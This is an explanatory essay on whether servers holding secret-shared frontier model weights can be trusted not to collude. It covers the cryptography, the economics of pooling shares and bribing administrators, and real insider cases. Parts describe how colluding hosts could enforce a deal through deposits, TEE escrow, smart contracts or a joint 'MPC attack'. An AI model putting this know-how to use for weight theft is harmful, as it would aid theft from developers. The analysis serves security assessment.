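# Whether the non-collusion assumption can hold for frontier model weights

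## What non-collusion means when model weights are split among servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several servers compute on data none of them can see. The protocols split the data into random-looking pieces and give each server one. The data stays secret only while the organisations running the servers keep their pieces apart, and the non-collusion assumption is that they do. Cryptographers have mostly studied this assumption for private inputs such as auction bids, medical notes or a chatbot user's prompts. The stakes are higher when the secret is a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, because combining the pieces even once exposes the whole model permanently.

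A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A computer multiplies each input by them to compute an answer. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. These fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nobody can take the copy back.

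The developer (the owner, from here on) may still want other people's machines to run the model. Cloud companies have the hardware, providers near the users can answer faster, and some customers want the model on their own premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give all of these as reasons to deploy a model without sharing it. Government policy can also encourage this. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, describes a US plan for data centres in partner countries, run by American cloud firms, where local employees or state agents might gain access to the machines. The weights are then only as secure as the least secure site that holds a copy. Splitting them is meant to avoid this problem by leaving no site with a complete copy.

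### Splitting a number

Suppose one weight is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and gives it to the first host. The owner then gives the second host 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Each number is called a share.

The owner drew the first host's 62 at random, so it has nothing to do with the weight. The second host's 45 doesn't reveal the weight either, because 45 is equally likely for every possible weight. Had the weight been 30, for example, the second host would have received 45 whenever the owner drew 85, and 85 is exactly as likely a draw as 62. A single share contains no information about the weight, so no amount of computing power helps a host that has only one.

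Real weights are fractions, so the owner first scales them up to whole numbers. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) turn 1.5 into 98,304 (1.5 × 2^16) and work modulo 2^64 instead of 100. Each host holds as many numbers as the model has weights. By contrast, when developers spread a large model over many chips, as they already do by putting different layers on different chips, each chip holds its part of the model in readable form.

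With additive shares like 62 and 45, all the hosts have to combine their shares before they can learn anything about the secret. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme lets the owner set a lower threshold, so that any t of the n hosts can recover it. The owner picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives host number i the value at i. Any t points determine the polynomial, while t − 1 points leave every secret equally possible. For two of three hosts, the polynomial is a straight line. The modulus has to be prime, and this example uses 101. To hide 7, the owner draws a random slope, 58, and the line 7 + 58x gives the three hosts 65, 22 and 80. The first two hosts can subtract their shares to get the slope (22 − 65 = −43, which is 58 modulo 101), then subtract the slope from the first share to get the secret (65 − 58 = 7). The first host alone has only one point,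 and for every possible secret, exactly one line passes through that point.

### Computing on shares

Adding shared numbers is easy because each host adds its own shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying a shared number by a public one is just as easy. Multiplying two secrets is harder, and running a model on a user's secret prompt requires multiplying secret weights by secret inputs throughout. The product of a weight and an input is (w₀ + w₁)(x₀ + x₁), which contains the terms w₀x₁ and w₁x₀, and neither host has both factors of either term.

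The usual remedy is a Beaver triple, made up of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The hosts hold shares of all three before they start. Here is the whole procedure modulo 100, for a weight of 7 and an input of 3.

| | Value | First host | Second host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weight w | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| input x | 3 | 90 | 13 |
| random a | 12 | 80 | 32 |
| random b | 33 | 51 | 82 |
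| c = a·b | 96 | 40 | 56 |
| d = w − a, which both hosts see | 95 | 82 | 13 |
| e = x − b, which both hosts see | 70 | 39 | 31 |
| c + d·b + e·a + d·e | 21 | 35 | 86 |

The hosts send each other their shares of d and e. They learn nothing from the totals, 95 and 70, because a and b are random and neither host knows them. Each host then computes the last row from its own shares, but only one of them adds d·e. The sum is right because w = a + d and x = b + e, so the last row is (a + d)(b + e) multiplied out. The hosts now hold 35 and 86, shares of 21, and neither has learned the weight, the input or the product.

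Pentyala and colleagues have a third party, the dealer, generate the triples. They assume that the dealer colludes with neither host, because the dealer and one host could together recover the weight, just as the two hosts could. In the table, both hosts see d = 95, and a dealer who remembers a = 12 can add the two to get 107, which is the weight. An owner can avoid this risk by acting as dealer itself, since it already knows its weights, or the hosts can generate the triples jointly using slower protocols.

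The exchange of d and e is the cheap part of the trouble. Between multiplications a neural network also applies steps that depend on whether a number is positive or negative, and a host can't read the sign off its share. A first host with 62 might be looking at 7, if the other share is 45, or at 93, which stands for −7, if the other share is 31. Working out the sign takes more messages. Pentyala and colleagues put the running time at roughly

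T ≈ T_comp + R·τ + S/BW,

where T_comp is the time for computing, R the number of rounds in which a host must wait for the other, τ the network delay, S the amount of data and BW the speed of the link. Their own system, built for a small model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins, treats the weights as public, which makes the multiplications by weights free of messages; it can keep the weights secret too, at a higher cost. For transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, *EncFormer* (2026) describes systems that use MPC alone as dominated by repeated interaction, and the resulting slowness limits how far apart the hosts can sit.

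### Splitting only the key

A similar-sounding arrangement needs less computation: the owner encrypts the weights and splits only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long. Rademacher's patent, *US 12621142 B2*, describes a master key split between a customer's key host and a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep data from the machine's operator. MPC recovers the key, and the model then runs inside the TEE.

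Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a related design, which the company calls early research. A keyserver checks cryptographic proof of what software a machine is running and releases the decryption key only if the proof is valid. Anthropic is also exploring a version in which other parties manage independent keyservers. NVIDIA's published reference design for vendors of frontier models follows the same sequence of encrypted delivery, proof and key release.

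In all of these schemes, the whole model is decrypted in one place. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) states that a model inside a TEE runs on unencrypted weights. Splitting the key therefore protects the weights only until the key is released. After that, an intruder who gets into the machine running the model needs no help from any keyholder. If the weights themselves are split, no machine holds the decrypted model, and an intruder on one host finds only random-looking numbers, even during computation. The security of a running model depends on non-collusion only in this second arrangement.

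### The assumption, stated exactly

For weights split with threshold t, the assumption is that no person, company, agency or intruder ever obtains the shares of t or more hosts, or equivalent information from what those hosts see while the protocol runs. Here, "pooling" means any such combination, whether the aim is to rebuild the weights or only to run the model in private. The lack of a time limit matters more for weights than for prompts because the same weights may stay in service for months. A share that leaks in March can be combined with one that leaks in October, unless the hosts have replaced all their shares with fresh ones in between.

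How large t can be depends on the protocol. Many protocols that use Shamir's scheme need an honest majority. When hosts multiply their points on two polynomials of degree t − 1, the products lie on a polynomial of degree 2t − 2. It takes 2t − 1 points to determine that polynomial, so n must be at least 2t − 1. With five hosts, t can be at most three, which keeps the weights secret if two hosts are corrupt but not if three are.

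Other protocols need only one honest host, so t = n, and all five hosts would have to pool their shares. Preparing the triples then takes heavier cryptography. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), a proposal for running generative models on decentralised networks, offers this kind of guarantee. So does every two-host protocol, since a majority of two hosts is both of them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on two servers, assumes that at most one server is corrupt, though by default it hides the prompt and the model is public.

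The word "honest" is misleading in these statements. A host counts as corrupt if an intruder has copied its disks, even if its staff follow every rule. It also counts as corrupt if it hands over its share under a court order.

Cryptographers also distinguish passive from active corruption. A passive attacker follows the protocol and studies what it sees, while an active one may send false values or stop partway. Protocols that resist active attackers add checks to every step, so they need more computation and communication. These checks don't prevent collusion above the threshold, because they catch false messages and hosts that collude passively send none. Such hosts can run the protocol and serve every customer correctly while copying their shares to each other outside the protocol.

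### Why no proof can supply it

To prove an MPC protocol secure, a cryptographer chooses a set of fewer than t corrupt hosts and gives everything they see to one imaginary attacker. The cryptographer then shows that a program without access to the weights could have produced a record indistinguishable from the attacker's, so what the attacker saw reveals nothing about the weights. Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova point out in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* that the single attacker represents collusion among the corrupt parties, and that the definition becomes meaningless once every party is corrupt. In a t-of-n scheme, the argument already fails at t corrupt hosts, because t shares determine the weights. The proof assumes that fewer than t hosts are corrupt and provides no evidence that this is true.

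It's hard to see how a better protocol could make pooling impossible. Shares that let the hosts cooperate to serve a customer also let them cooperate for their own purposes. "Collusion-free" protocols prevent their messages from doubling as a secret channel between the parties, but the constructions that Kamara and colleagues cite depend on physical devices such as ballot boxes or on a trusted mediator. They also close only the channel inside the protocol, so two hosts can still talk by telephone. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about private database lookups, because servers have too many unobserved ways to communicate for the protocol itself to solve the problem.

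Kamara and colleagues formally define a non-colluding adversary, essentially as one that "avoids revealing any useful information to other parties". The definition makes the assumption precise but no more likely to hold. Their reasons for expecting it to hold in practice are not mathematical: collusion may be infeasible or too costly, physical barriers, the law or conflicting interests may prevent it, and separate attackers may lack the means to break into the same system.

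### Whether any frontier developer does this

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced that it serves a model from split weights. The systems these companies have announced rely on TEEs. In November, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, the service keeps prompts and responses encrypted inside isolated hardware, so the secret it is meant to protect is the customer's data. Cohere's *Security Model* also places the trust boundary around a TEE. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta have systems of this type in production. The Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal from the company OPAQUE, is designed to protect weights, but it too relies on hardware, tying the weights to approved chips. Pogorelec (2026), in *A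 new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

No developer is publicly known to split frontier weights among servers, probably because of the cost. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) finds that confidential use of language models at scale currently depends on TEEs, and *OpenPcc* (2026) calls the cryptographic alternatives impractical so far for models of that size. A developer could be splitting weights without saying so, but the cost makes that seem improbable. The non-collusion assumption therefore hasn't been publicly tested on frontier weights, so the evidence on it has to come from other secrets and other industries.

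### Four ways it can fail

The hosts can agree to pool their shares, because each gains more from the whole model than from its fee. A government can order them to hand over their shares, although Kamara and colleagues count the law as one of the safeguards against collusion. Hosts with different names can be under common control through a parent company, an administrator with access to both, or a landlord who owns the building. A flaw in a chip or program that several hosts use can let a single intruder into all of them. Only an agreement among the hosts requires them to want the weights, and how much they would want them depends on what the whole model is worth.

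## What the hosts would gain by pooling their shares

A host has a financial reason to pool its share if its part of the model's value exceeds what it expects to lose. Write V for what the whole model is worth to the hosts that take part, aᵢ for the fraction that goes to host i, and Lᵢ for that host's expected loss. The loss includes fines and damages, the profit on contracts that customers would cancel, and the later business that a damaged reputation would cost. All of it counts only in proportion to the chance that somebody finds out. A coalition of t hosts pools if

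aᵢ·V > Lᵢ for every member i.

If the members can pay each other, they can choose the fractions freely, and the t conditions reduce to the single condition that V exceeds the sum of the members' losses.

Suppose that any two of three hosts can rebuild the weights, and that the hosts' expected losses from colluding are $1 billion, $3 billion and $20 billion. The two hosts with the least to lose would pool their shares if the model were worth more than $4 billion. They don't need the third host's share, so its $20 billion loss wouldn't deter them. If all three shares were needed, the model would have to be worth more than $24 billion. An owner who hires one famous company and two obscure ones may therefore get only the protection that the obscure ones offer.

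### What a copy is worth

Frontier weights have no public market, so V can only be estimated indirectly, for example from what a buyer would save by not training a similar model. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale puts the cost of training a frontier model at "many millions of dollars", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), which gives a very loose lower bound. The company's total computing bill gives an upper bound. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), by an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, puts that bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That money also paid for serving customers, so a single training run must have cost much less. But the bill for the final run leaves out the failed experiments and salaries behind it, which a thief also avoids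 paying for.

Revenue gives a larger number. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, which comes to roughly $850 million a month. A thief would keep more of each dollar because they hadn't paid for the research. But Anthropic's revenue comes from several models and a brand that customers trust, and the hosts could hardly advertise a stolen copy. If they secretly earned 1% of Anthropic's revenue, they would take in about $57 million a month.

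A lagging rival would gain time. If it spent on computing at Anthropic's rate, catching up three months sooner would save it at most $10 billion, and less in practice because it would still need computing to serve customers. A state might want the model for finding weaknesses in an adversary's software or for weapons research, and sales figures don't measure that value.

Estimates from these approaches range from tens of millions of dollars, on the lowest reading of the prospectus, to tens of billions. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much of the model's value a thief could use.

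### One leak, many months of value

A monthly figure understates what the hosts would gain, because a stolen model keeps working. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated how large a penalty must be to deter a coalition that can offend once and keep profiting. Their main case is a blockchain whose users encrypt their transactions until the order is fixed, so that nobody can trade ahead of them. A committee holds shares of the decryption key. If enough members sell the key to a trader, the trader can read every later batch encrypted under it.

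Time in their model runs in rounds. The coalition can earn vᵣ from access to round r, and a leak at round t opens a set of rounds R(t). A dollar one round later is worth δ dollars now, where δ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. The leak is then worth

Λ(t) = Σ δ^(r−t)·vᵣ, summed over the rounds r in R(t).

The coalition stays honest exactly when its expected penalty is at least Λ(t) for every t. This follows because Lin and colleagues assume that a leak is public and ends the coalition's role in the system, so the coalition can leak only once and only has to choose when. Leaking at round t earns Λ(t) minus the penalty. If that is never positive, the coalition cannot gain by leaking. If it is positive at some round, the coalition can gain by behaving well until then and leaking.

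When a leak stays useful forever and every round is worth the same amount v, the sum is v/(1−δ). In an example from Lin and colleagues, each round is worth $50,000 and δ = 0.95, so the penalty has to reach $1 million. With a new key every round, a $50,000 penalty would be enough, because the old key would open nothing new. With a new key every four rounds, the penalty would have to be about $185,000.

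Hosts that pool their shares obtain the weights themselves, which the owner cannot revoke as it could a stolen key. Issuing new shares after that does not take the weights back. The owner can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete, so a single leak lets the hosts use the model for as long as it is useful.

How long stolen weights stay valuable depends partly on how quickly equally capable models get cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and finds that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. By then, anyone could have matched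 a stolen copy of o3 on this test by renting a much cheaper model.

Suppose, then, that a stolen model's value also falls 13-fold a year. It keeps 13^(−1/12), or about 0.81, of its value from each month to the next. A steady decline enters the sum just as a discount factor does, so the leak is worth

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.2 months of current value

(5.2 was calculated before 0.81 was rounded.) Using other rates of decline changes the answer less than one might expect. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower average of 5- to 10-fold a year.

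| Fall in value per year | Kept from month to month | Worth of one leak, in months of current value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75-fold | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 13-fold | 0.81 | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | 0.83 | 5.7 |
| 5-fold | 0.87 | 8.0 |
| 4.7-fold | 0.88 | 8.3 |

At 5.2 months, a copy that earned all of Anthropic's revenue would be worth about $29 billion, and one that earned 1% of it would be worth about $290 million. Lin and colleagues also show that each host's expected penalty must be at least the value of the leak divided by the threshold t, if all hosts stand to lose the same amount and a larger coalition gets no more for the weights than a smaller one. With a threshold of three, that is nearly $10 billion per host in the first case and just under $100 million in the second. A large cloud company could plausibly have either amount at risk, but a small hosting firm might not have even the smaller one.

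The 13-fold rate is only a proxy for how fast a stolen model loses value, because it measures the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The value could fall faster, because many customers abandon a model as soon as a better one appears, however cheap the old one has become. It could also fall more slowly, because a model that can find flaws in power-grid software remains dangerous until someone fixes them, even if a newer model finds them for less. A thief can also train the copy further, which may keep it useful for longer.

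The assumption that leaks are public matters more. Hosts that pool weights have a strong reason to keep quiet, and if nobody notices, they stay in the system, receive shares of the owner's next model, and can pool those too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified leakers would receive the replacement keys, and that a coalition that could keep leaking after a single charge would collect the value of every later round. If each new model restores the value that the last one lost, v stops falling and only ordinary interest discounts it. At 1% a month, the formula then gives 100 months of value instead of 5.2.

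Secrecy also shrinks the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If hosts think they have a one-in-ten chance of exposure, deterring a leak worth $290 million takes $2.9 billion in fines and other losses.

### Cheaper ways to get a similar model

A buyer compares the stolen weights with what it could get legally, or at least more easily. One alternative is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone with an account can collect such answers without any host betraying anybody. But models distilled through queries typically fall well short of their teachers, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. The stolen weights therefore still have value, but a buyer should pay only for the difference in quality, plus what the distillation would have cost.

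Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, also limit the price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. But the gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

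If a free model catches up after a year, the value of a leak falls only slightly, because most of that value comes earlier. Suppose the stolen copy's value falls 13-fold a year and drops to zero when the free model catches up. The leak is then worth 4.8 months of current value, compared with 5.2 if no free model catches up. If one catches up after six months, the leak is still worth 3.8 months.

For some uses the substitutes are already close. The same Stanford report gives ratings from the Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's leading model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. On the site's chess-style scale, this 54-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. A buyer who wanted a pleasant chatbot would have little reason to risk prison for so small an improvement. Votes on chatbot answers are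 weaker evidence of how models perform on long programming jobs or difficult research, where a small lead in ability can decide whether the work succeeds.

A thief also needs chips, software and people who know how to use them, which hosts can supply far more easily than an ordinary criminal can. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself. A cloud company has many thousands of such chips. Hosts running MPC also already know the model's structure, because they need it to know which shares to multiply. They lack the owner's training data and methods, so they could run and adapt the stolen model but could not easily build its successor.

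Computing power matters more for serving the public on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. A country short of chips would struggle to offer a stolen frontier model to its whole population, but it could still run a few hundred copies for its intelligence services.

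### Unreleased models and state buyers

Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a rival can't distill a model that the owner has never released. There may also be no open model of similar capability. The hosts would then be selling something the buyer couldn't get anywhere else, and the buyer would also learn what the owner's next product can do.

Anthropic has shown that it will accept delays to protect such models. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest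 frontier model to address security*). Nobody can work out a price from the delay, because the extra time is also for alignment work and the company hasn't said what six weeks cost it. Still, Anthropic is in a close race and gave up time that its competitors could use.

A state buyer can raise the prize, V, because it can use the model internally without selling anything. A private buyer has to make its money back, which is hard to do without exposing the copy to people who might recognise it. A state can also reduce the hosts' losses, L, for example by replacing the contracts they would lose or sheltering the people involved from prosecution.

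### What a company risks and what its employees risk

So far the host has been a single decision-maker, and a company in that position would have a lot to lose. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Much of this is for Anthropic's own dedicated infrastructure, but a supplier with just 1% of the total would have about $9 billion in sales to Anthropic. If a fifth of that is profit, the supplier would lose $1.8 billion by being caught. Its third of a $290 million prize would be worth the risk only if the chance of discovery were below about 5%. This estimate excludes fines and the loss of other customers.

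The calculation is different for an administrator who can copy the share. If he expects to earn $300,000 a year for another twenty years, a buyer could cover his lost earnings with $6 million, even if he were sure to lose his job. Bribing one administrator at each of three hosts would cost $18 million. A rule that two people must approve any access would double the number of bribes and raise the total to $36 million, which is still about an eighth of the $290 million prize. The risk of prison would push the price higher. The billions that the companies would lose matter here only if they lead the companies to watch their administrators more closely.

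Known bribery cases suggest that insiders often sell access for much less than it is worth. Between 2012 and 2017, Muhammad Fahd paid employees at an AT&T call centre in Washington State to unlock phones for him and later to install malicious software on the company's network. He paid more than $1 million in bribes, including $428,500 to one employee, and AT&T lost over $200 million. In July 2025, Brazilian police arrested an employee of C&M Software, a company that links banks to the national payment system. They said he had sold his login and further help to hackers for about 15,000 reais (less than $3,000). The hackers stole more than 500 million reais (around $100 million).

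Large bribes can also fail. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to plant malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which went to the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served, roughly ten months.

Prosecutions for stealing AI secrets have mostly concerned engineers who wanted a better job or a company of their own. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Starting in 2022, he copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account. Prosecutors said a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

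Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project before founding a start-up that Uber bought, was punished more lightly. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him the following January, before he had served any of it. Uber had by then settled with Waymo, Google's sister company, for shares worth about $245 million, far more than the roughly $757,000 the court ordered Levandowski to pay Google in restitution.

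None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model, and they are a biased sample, since undiscovered schemes are missing. They do show how little money it can take to corrupt one person at one company. Splitting the weights forces a buyer to succeed at t companies, which raises the risk of being reported as well as the total cost of the bribes. If each administrator independently has an even chance of reporting the offer, as the Tesla employee did, and a single report ends the scheme, a buyer who needs three administrators succeeds only one time in eight.

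## How hosts that distrust each other could still strike a deal

Hosts may fail to pool their shares even when all of them would benefit, because one has to hand over its share before getting anything back. A host willing to betray the owner might also betray its partner. If fear of betrayal reliably stopped hosts from dealing with each other, the weights would be safe even with dishonest hosts.

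### Why neither host would send its share

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, gave the best-known argument that hosts that distrust each other could still strike a deal. They assume that each holder of a share cares only about who learns the secret. Each wants to learn it and prefers that fewer of the others do. They also assume that all holders decide at the same moment whether to send their shares, and that nobody can pass off a fake share as real.

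Suppose two hosts need each other's shares. A copy of the model would be worth $290 million to one host if the other has none, but only $100 million to each if both have one, because they would compete for the same customers. If only one host has a copy, the other would lose $50 million of business. The table gives the first host's payoff and then the second's, in millions of dollars.

| | Second host sends | Second host withholds |
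| --- | --- | --- |
| First host sends | 100, 100 | −50, 290 |
| First host withholds | 290, −50 | 0, 0 |

The first host does better by withholding whether or not the second sends. It gets 290 instead of 100 if the second sends, and 0 instead of −50 if the second withholds. The second host faces the same choice, so neither sends, although both would gain if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With more hosts the temptation to withhold is weaker, because one host's decision often changes nothing, but withholding is still never worse than sending and is sometimes better.

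Sending the shares in small pieces doesn't help if the hosts know which message will be the last. No host has a reason to send that message, so no host has a reason to send the one before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that this happens in every protocol with a known limit on its length. They also proved that protocols without a limit fail when there are only two hosts.

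For three or more hosts, Halpern and Teague found a protocol that works by keeping every host unsure which round will be the last. In a simplified version, three hosts each toss a coin and send their shares only on heads. They then have to reveal their coins. If nobody cheated but some shares are missing, they start again with fresh shares. A host that tosses heads and withholds its share learns the secret alone if both of the others also tossed heads, which happens one time in four. Otherwise the others see that it cheated and stop for good. If having the only copy is again worth $290 million and a shared copy $100 million, a cheating host earns $72.5 million on average, less than the $100 million it would get by cooperating. This version has a flaw that lets one host learn the secret alone when exactly two coins land heads, but the full protocol fixes it. The fresh shares would normally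 come from the owner, but the hosts can instead produce them through a joint computation. So even in Halpern and Teague's own model, distrust is a lasting obstacle only when there are just two hosts.

### When the hosts would rather sell

Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, dispute the preferences that the argument assumes. They write that Halpern and Teague's secret is like a map to buried treasure, where each extra person who knows the location reduces everyone's share. Many secrets are different. In the Soviet Union, any two of three top officials could together launch a nuclear missile, and they cared whether the missile was launched, not who knew the code. For such secrets, Desmedt and Slinko find stable outcomes in which a group just large enough to act does so, provided that each member gains more than it loses by taking part.

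They also claim that a private swap of shares between two of the three holders is an equilibrium under the original preferences. That seems wrong, since either of the two could withhold its own share and be the only one to learn the secret.

Whether weights are like buried treasure depends on who will use them. Two hosts that each want to sell a chatbot are after the same customers, so the table describes them well. But suppose an intelligence service promises each host $145 million once it has a working copy. Neither host needs the weights for itself, and neither gains anything if the sale falls through. Each host now does best by sending if the other sends and withholding if the other withholds, so they still need some confidence in each other, but neither is tempted to cheat. The remaining risk is that the buyer won't pay.

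### Promises that a court won't enforce

Whether the buyer pays first or the hosts deliver first, the side that goes first may get nothing in return. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that this problem, known as fair exchange, has no solution without a trusted third party. Honest businesses use escrow agents and courts as that third party, but no court will enforce a contract to steal a model.

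*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang et al., 2017) shows that collusion can depend on whether the colluders can bind each other to their agreement. In its setting, a client gives the same job to two cloud companies and compares the results, so the clouds can cheat safely only by agreeing on the same wrong answer. The client takes a deposit from each and gives a lone cheater's deposit to the honest cloud, so each cloud can profit by betraying the other. But if the clouds sign a secret contract under which each forfeits a deposit if it breaks their agreement, colluding becomes the better strategy again.

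The same remedy works for the hosts in the table above. A host gains at most $190 million by withholding its share, so if each host forfeits a $200 million deposit for not sending its share, each does better by sending it, whatever the other host does. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, call such arrangements "smart collusion", a term that also covers contracts that punish informers.

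### Doing without a trusted go-between

Somebody still has to hold the deposits and judge who broke the deal. Cryptographers have described several ways for a machine or a protocol to do this, including one that makes most of the job unnecessary.

Hosts can feed their shares into a joint computation instead of sending them to each other. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "MPC attack". Hosts of split weights already run such a computation for customers, so they could run their own prompts through it and keep the answers.

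No single host could take the model at any point. The hosts must exchange shares of each answer at the end, and Desmedt and Slinko note that Halpern and Teague's problem can return at this step. But a host that withholds its share gains one answer, worth perhaps a few cents, and loses its partner's cooperation. The disadvantage for the hosts is that the model runs as slowly for them as for customers, and they have no copy to sell.

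A trusted execution environment (TEE) could act as the escrow agent. Both hosts would send their shares to the TEE after checking proof of which program it is running, and the program would release a copy to both or to neither. But whoever houses the machine has physical access to it, and *TEE-BFT* (2025), which estimates what it would take to make TEE operators collude, conservatively assumes that such access is enough to extract the secrets inside. Hosts worried about this would want to rent the machine from a company outside the deal.

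### Contracts that pay for a crime

A buyer can also lock its payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). The contract can hold money and pay it out by a fixed rule that neither side can change. Soon after Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that supports smart contracts, launched in 2015, Juels, Kosba and Shi examined how criminals might use them in *The Ring of Gyges*. They asked whether a contract could be "commission-fair", meaning that the crime and the payment either both happen or both don't.

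One example from Juels and colleagues is a contract that offers a reward for the private key of a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The thief submits the encrypted key with a mathematical proof that it is the right one. A simple version of the contract fails because the victim can make the key worthless by revoking it and then claim the reward. Juels and colleagues fixed this by having the contract pay less if the key is revoked early. A buyer of weights wouldn't need the fix, because the owner cannot revoke a model.

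In 2018, Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* extended the idea from single crimes to cartels. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that manages its money and votes through smart contracts. A Dark DAO secretly buys votes in other organisations. It runs inside TEEs, so possibly nobody, including its creator, can tell how many members it has or how much money they have pledged. It can also wait to act until enough members have joined, so a failed attempt need never come to light. But according to the post, the scheme would have needed a licence from Intel, and flaws in the chips could expose it.

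Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built the first working prototype of a Dark DAO five years later. It lets a briber use a member's voting key only for the agreed vote. They did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders still controlled most DAOs, so a briber had little need to organise many small holders.

The bribery contracts of Soóki-Tóth and colleagues target Ethereum itself. Its validators, who each deposit 32 ether (the network's currency), vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. One contract buys votes to remove a block that the network has already seen, another pays validators to leave, and a third auctions influence over the random numbers that decide who proposes future blocks. All three pay automatically once a validator proves it did what the briber asked. None of these acts would cost the validator its deposit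 under Ethereum's rules.

The team implemented all three and measured the fees for running them. At July 2025 prices, creating a contract, offering a bribe and claiming it cost between $8 and $10 altogether. They calculated the size of the bribes from network data and a model of validators' incentives. Removing a block would take a bribe of less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, in every case where the attack works. Persuading a validator to leave would take 9.23 ether, or about $34,000. In their example, about 318,000 validators would have to leave for the largest group to raise its share of the network from 23.9% to 33%. Bribing them all would cost nearly $11 billion, and the briber would need an outside source of profit to make it worthwhile.

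The fees show that strangers can now enforce a corrupt bargain for almost nothing. The small bribe for removing a block is a weaker guide to what bribing a host of model weights would cost, because a validator gives up only a tiny reward by voting the wrong way, while a large host could lose billions of dollars in contracts.

### Whether a buyer could check the goods

An Ethereum contract can verify a validator's signature in one step, but it can't check a share of a weight this way, because any other number looks just as plausible. Verifiable secret sharing, which Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) study, makes each share checkable, but an owner who uses it would also help a dishonest buyer.

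Without it, a spare share can expose a fake. In the two-of-three example, the hosts hold 65, 22 and 80, modulo 101. If the second host claims to hold 23, the straight line through the first two shares gives 82 for the third host, not 80. The buyer then knows that somebody lied, but not who. If the owner used additive shares, there is no spare, and the buyer finds out only when the rebuilt model produces nonsense.

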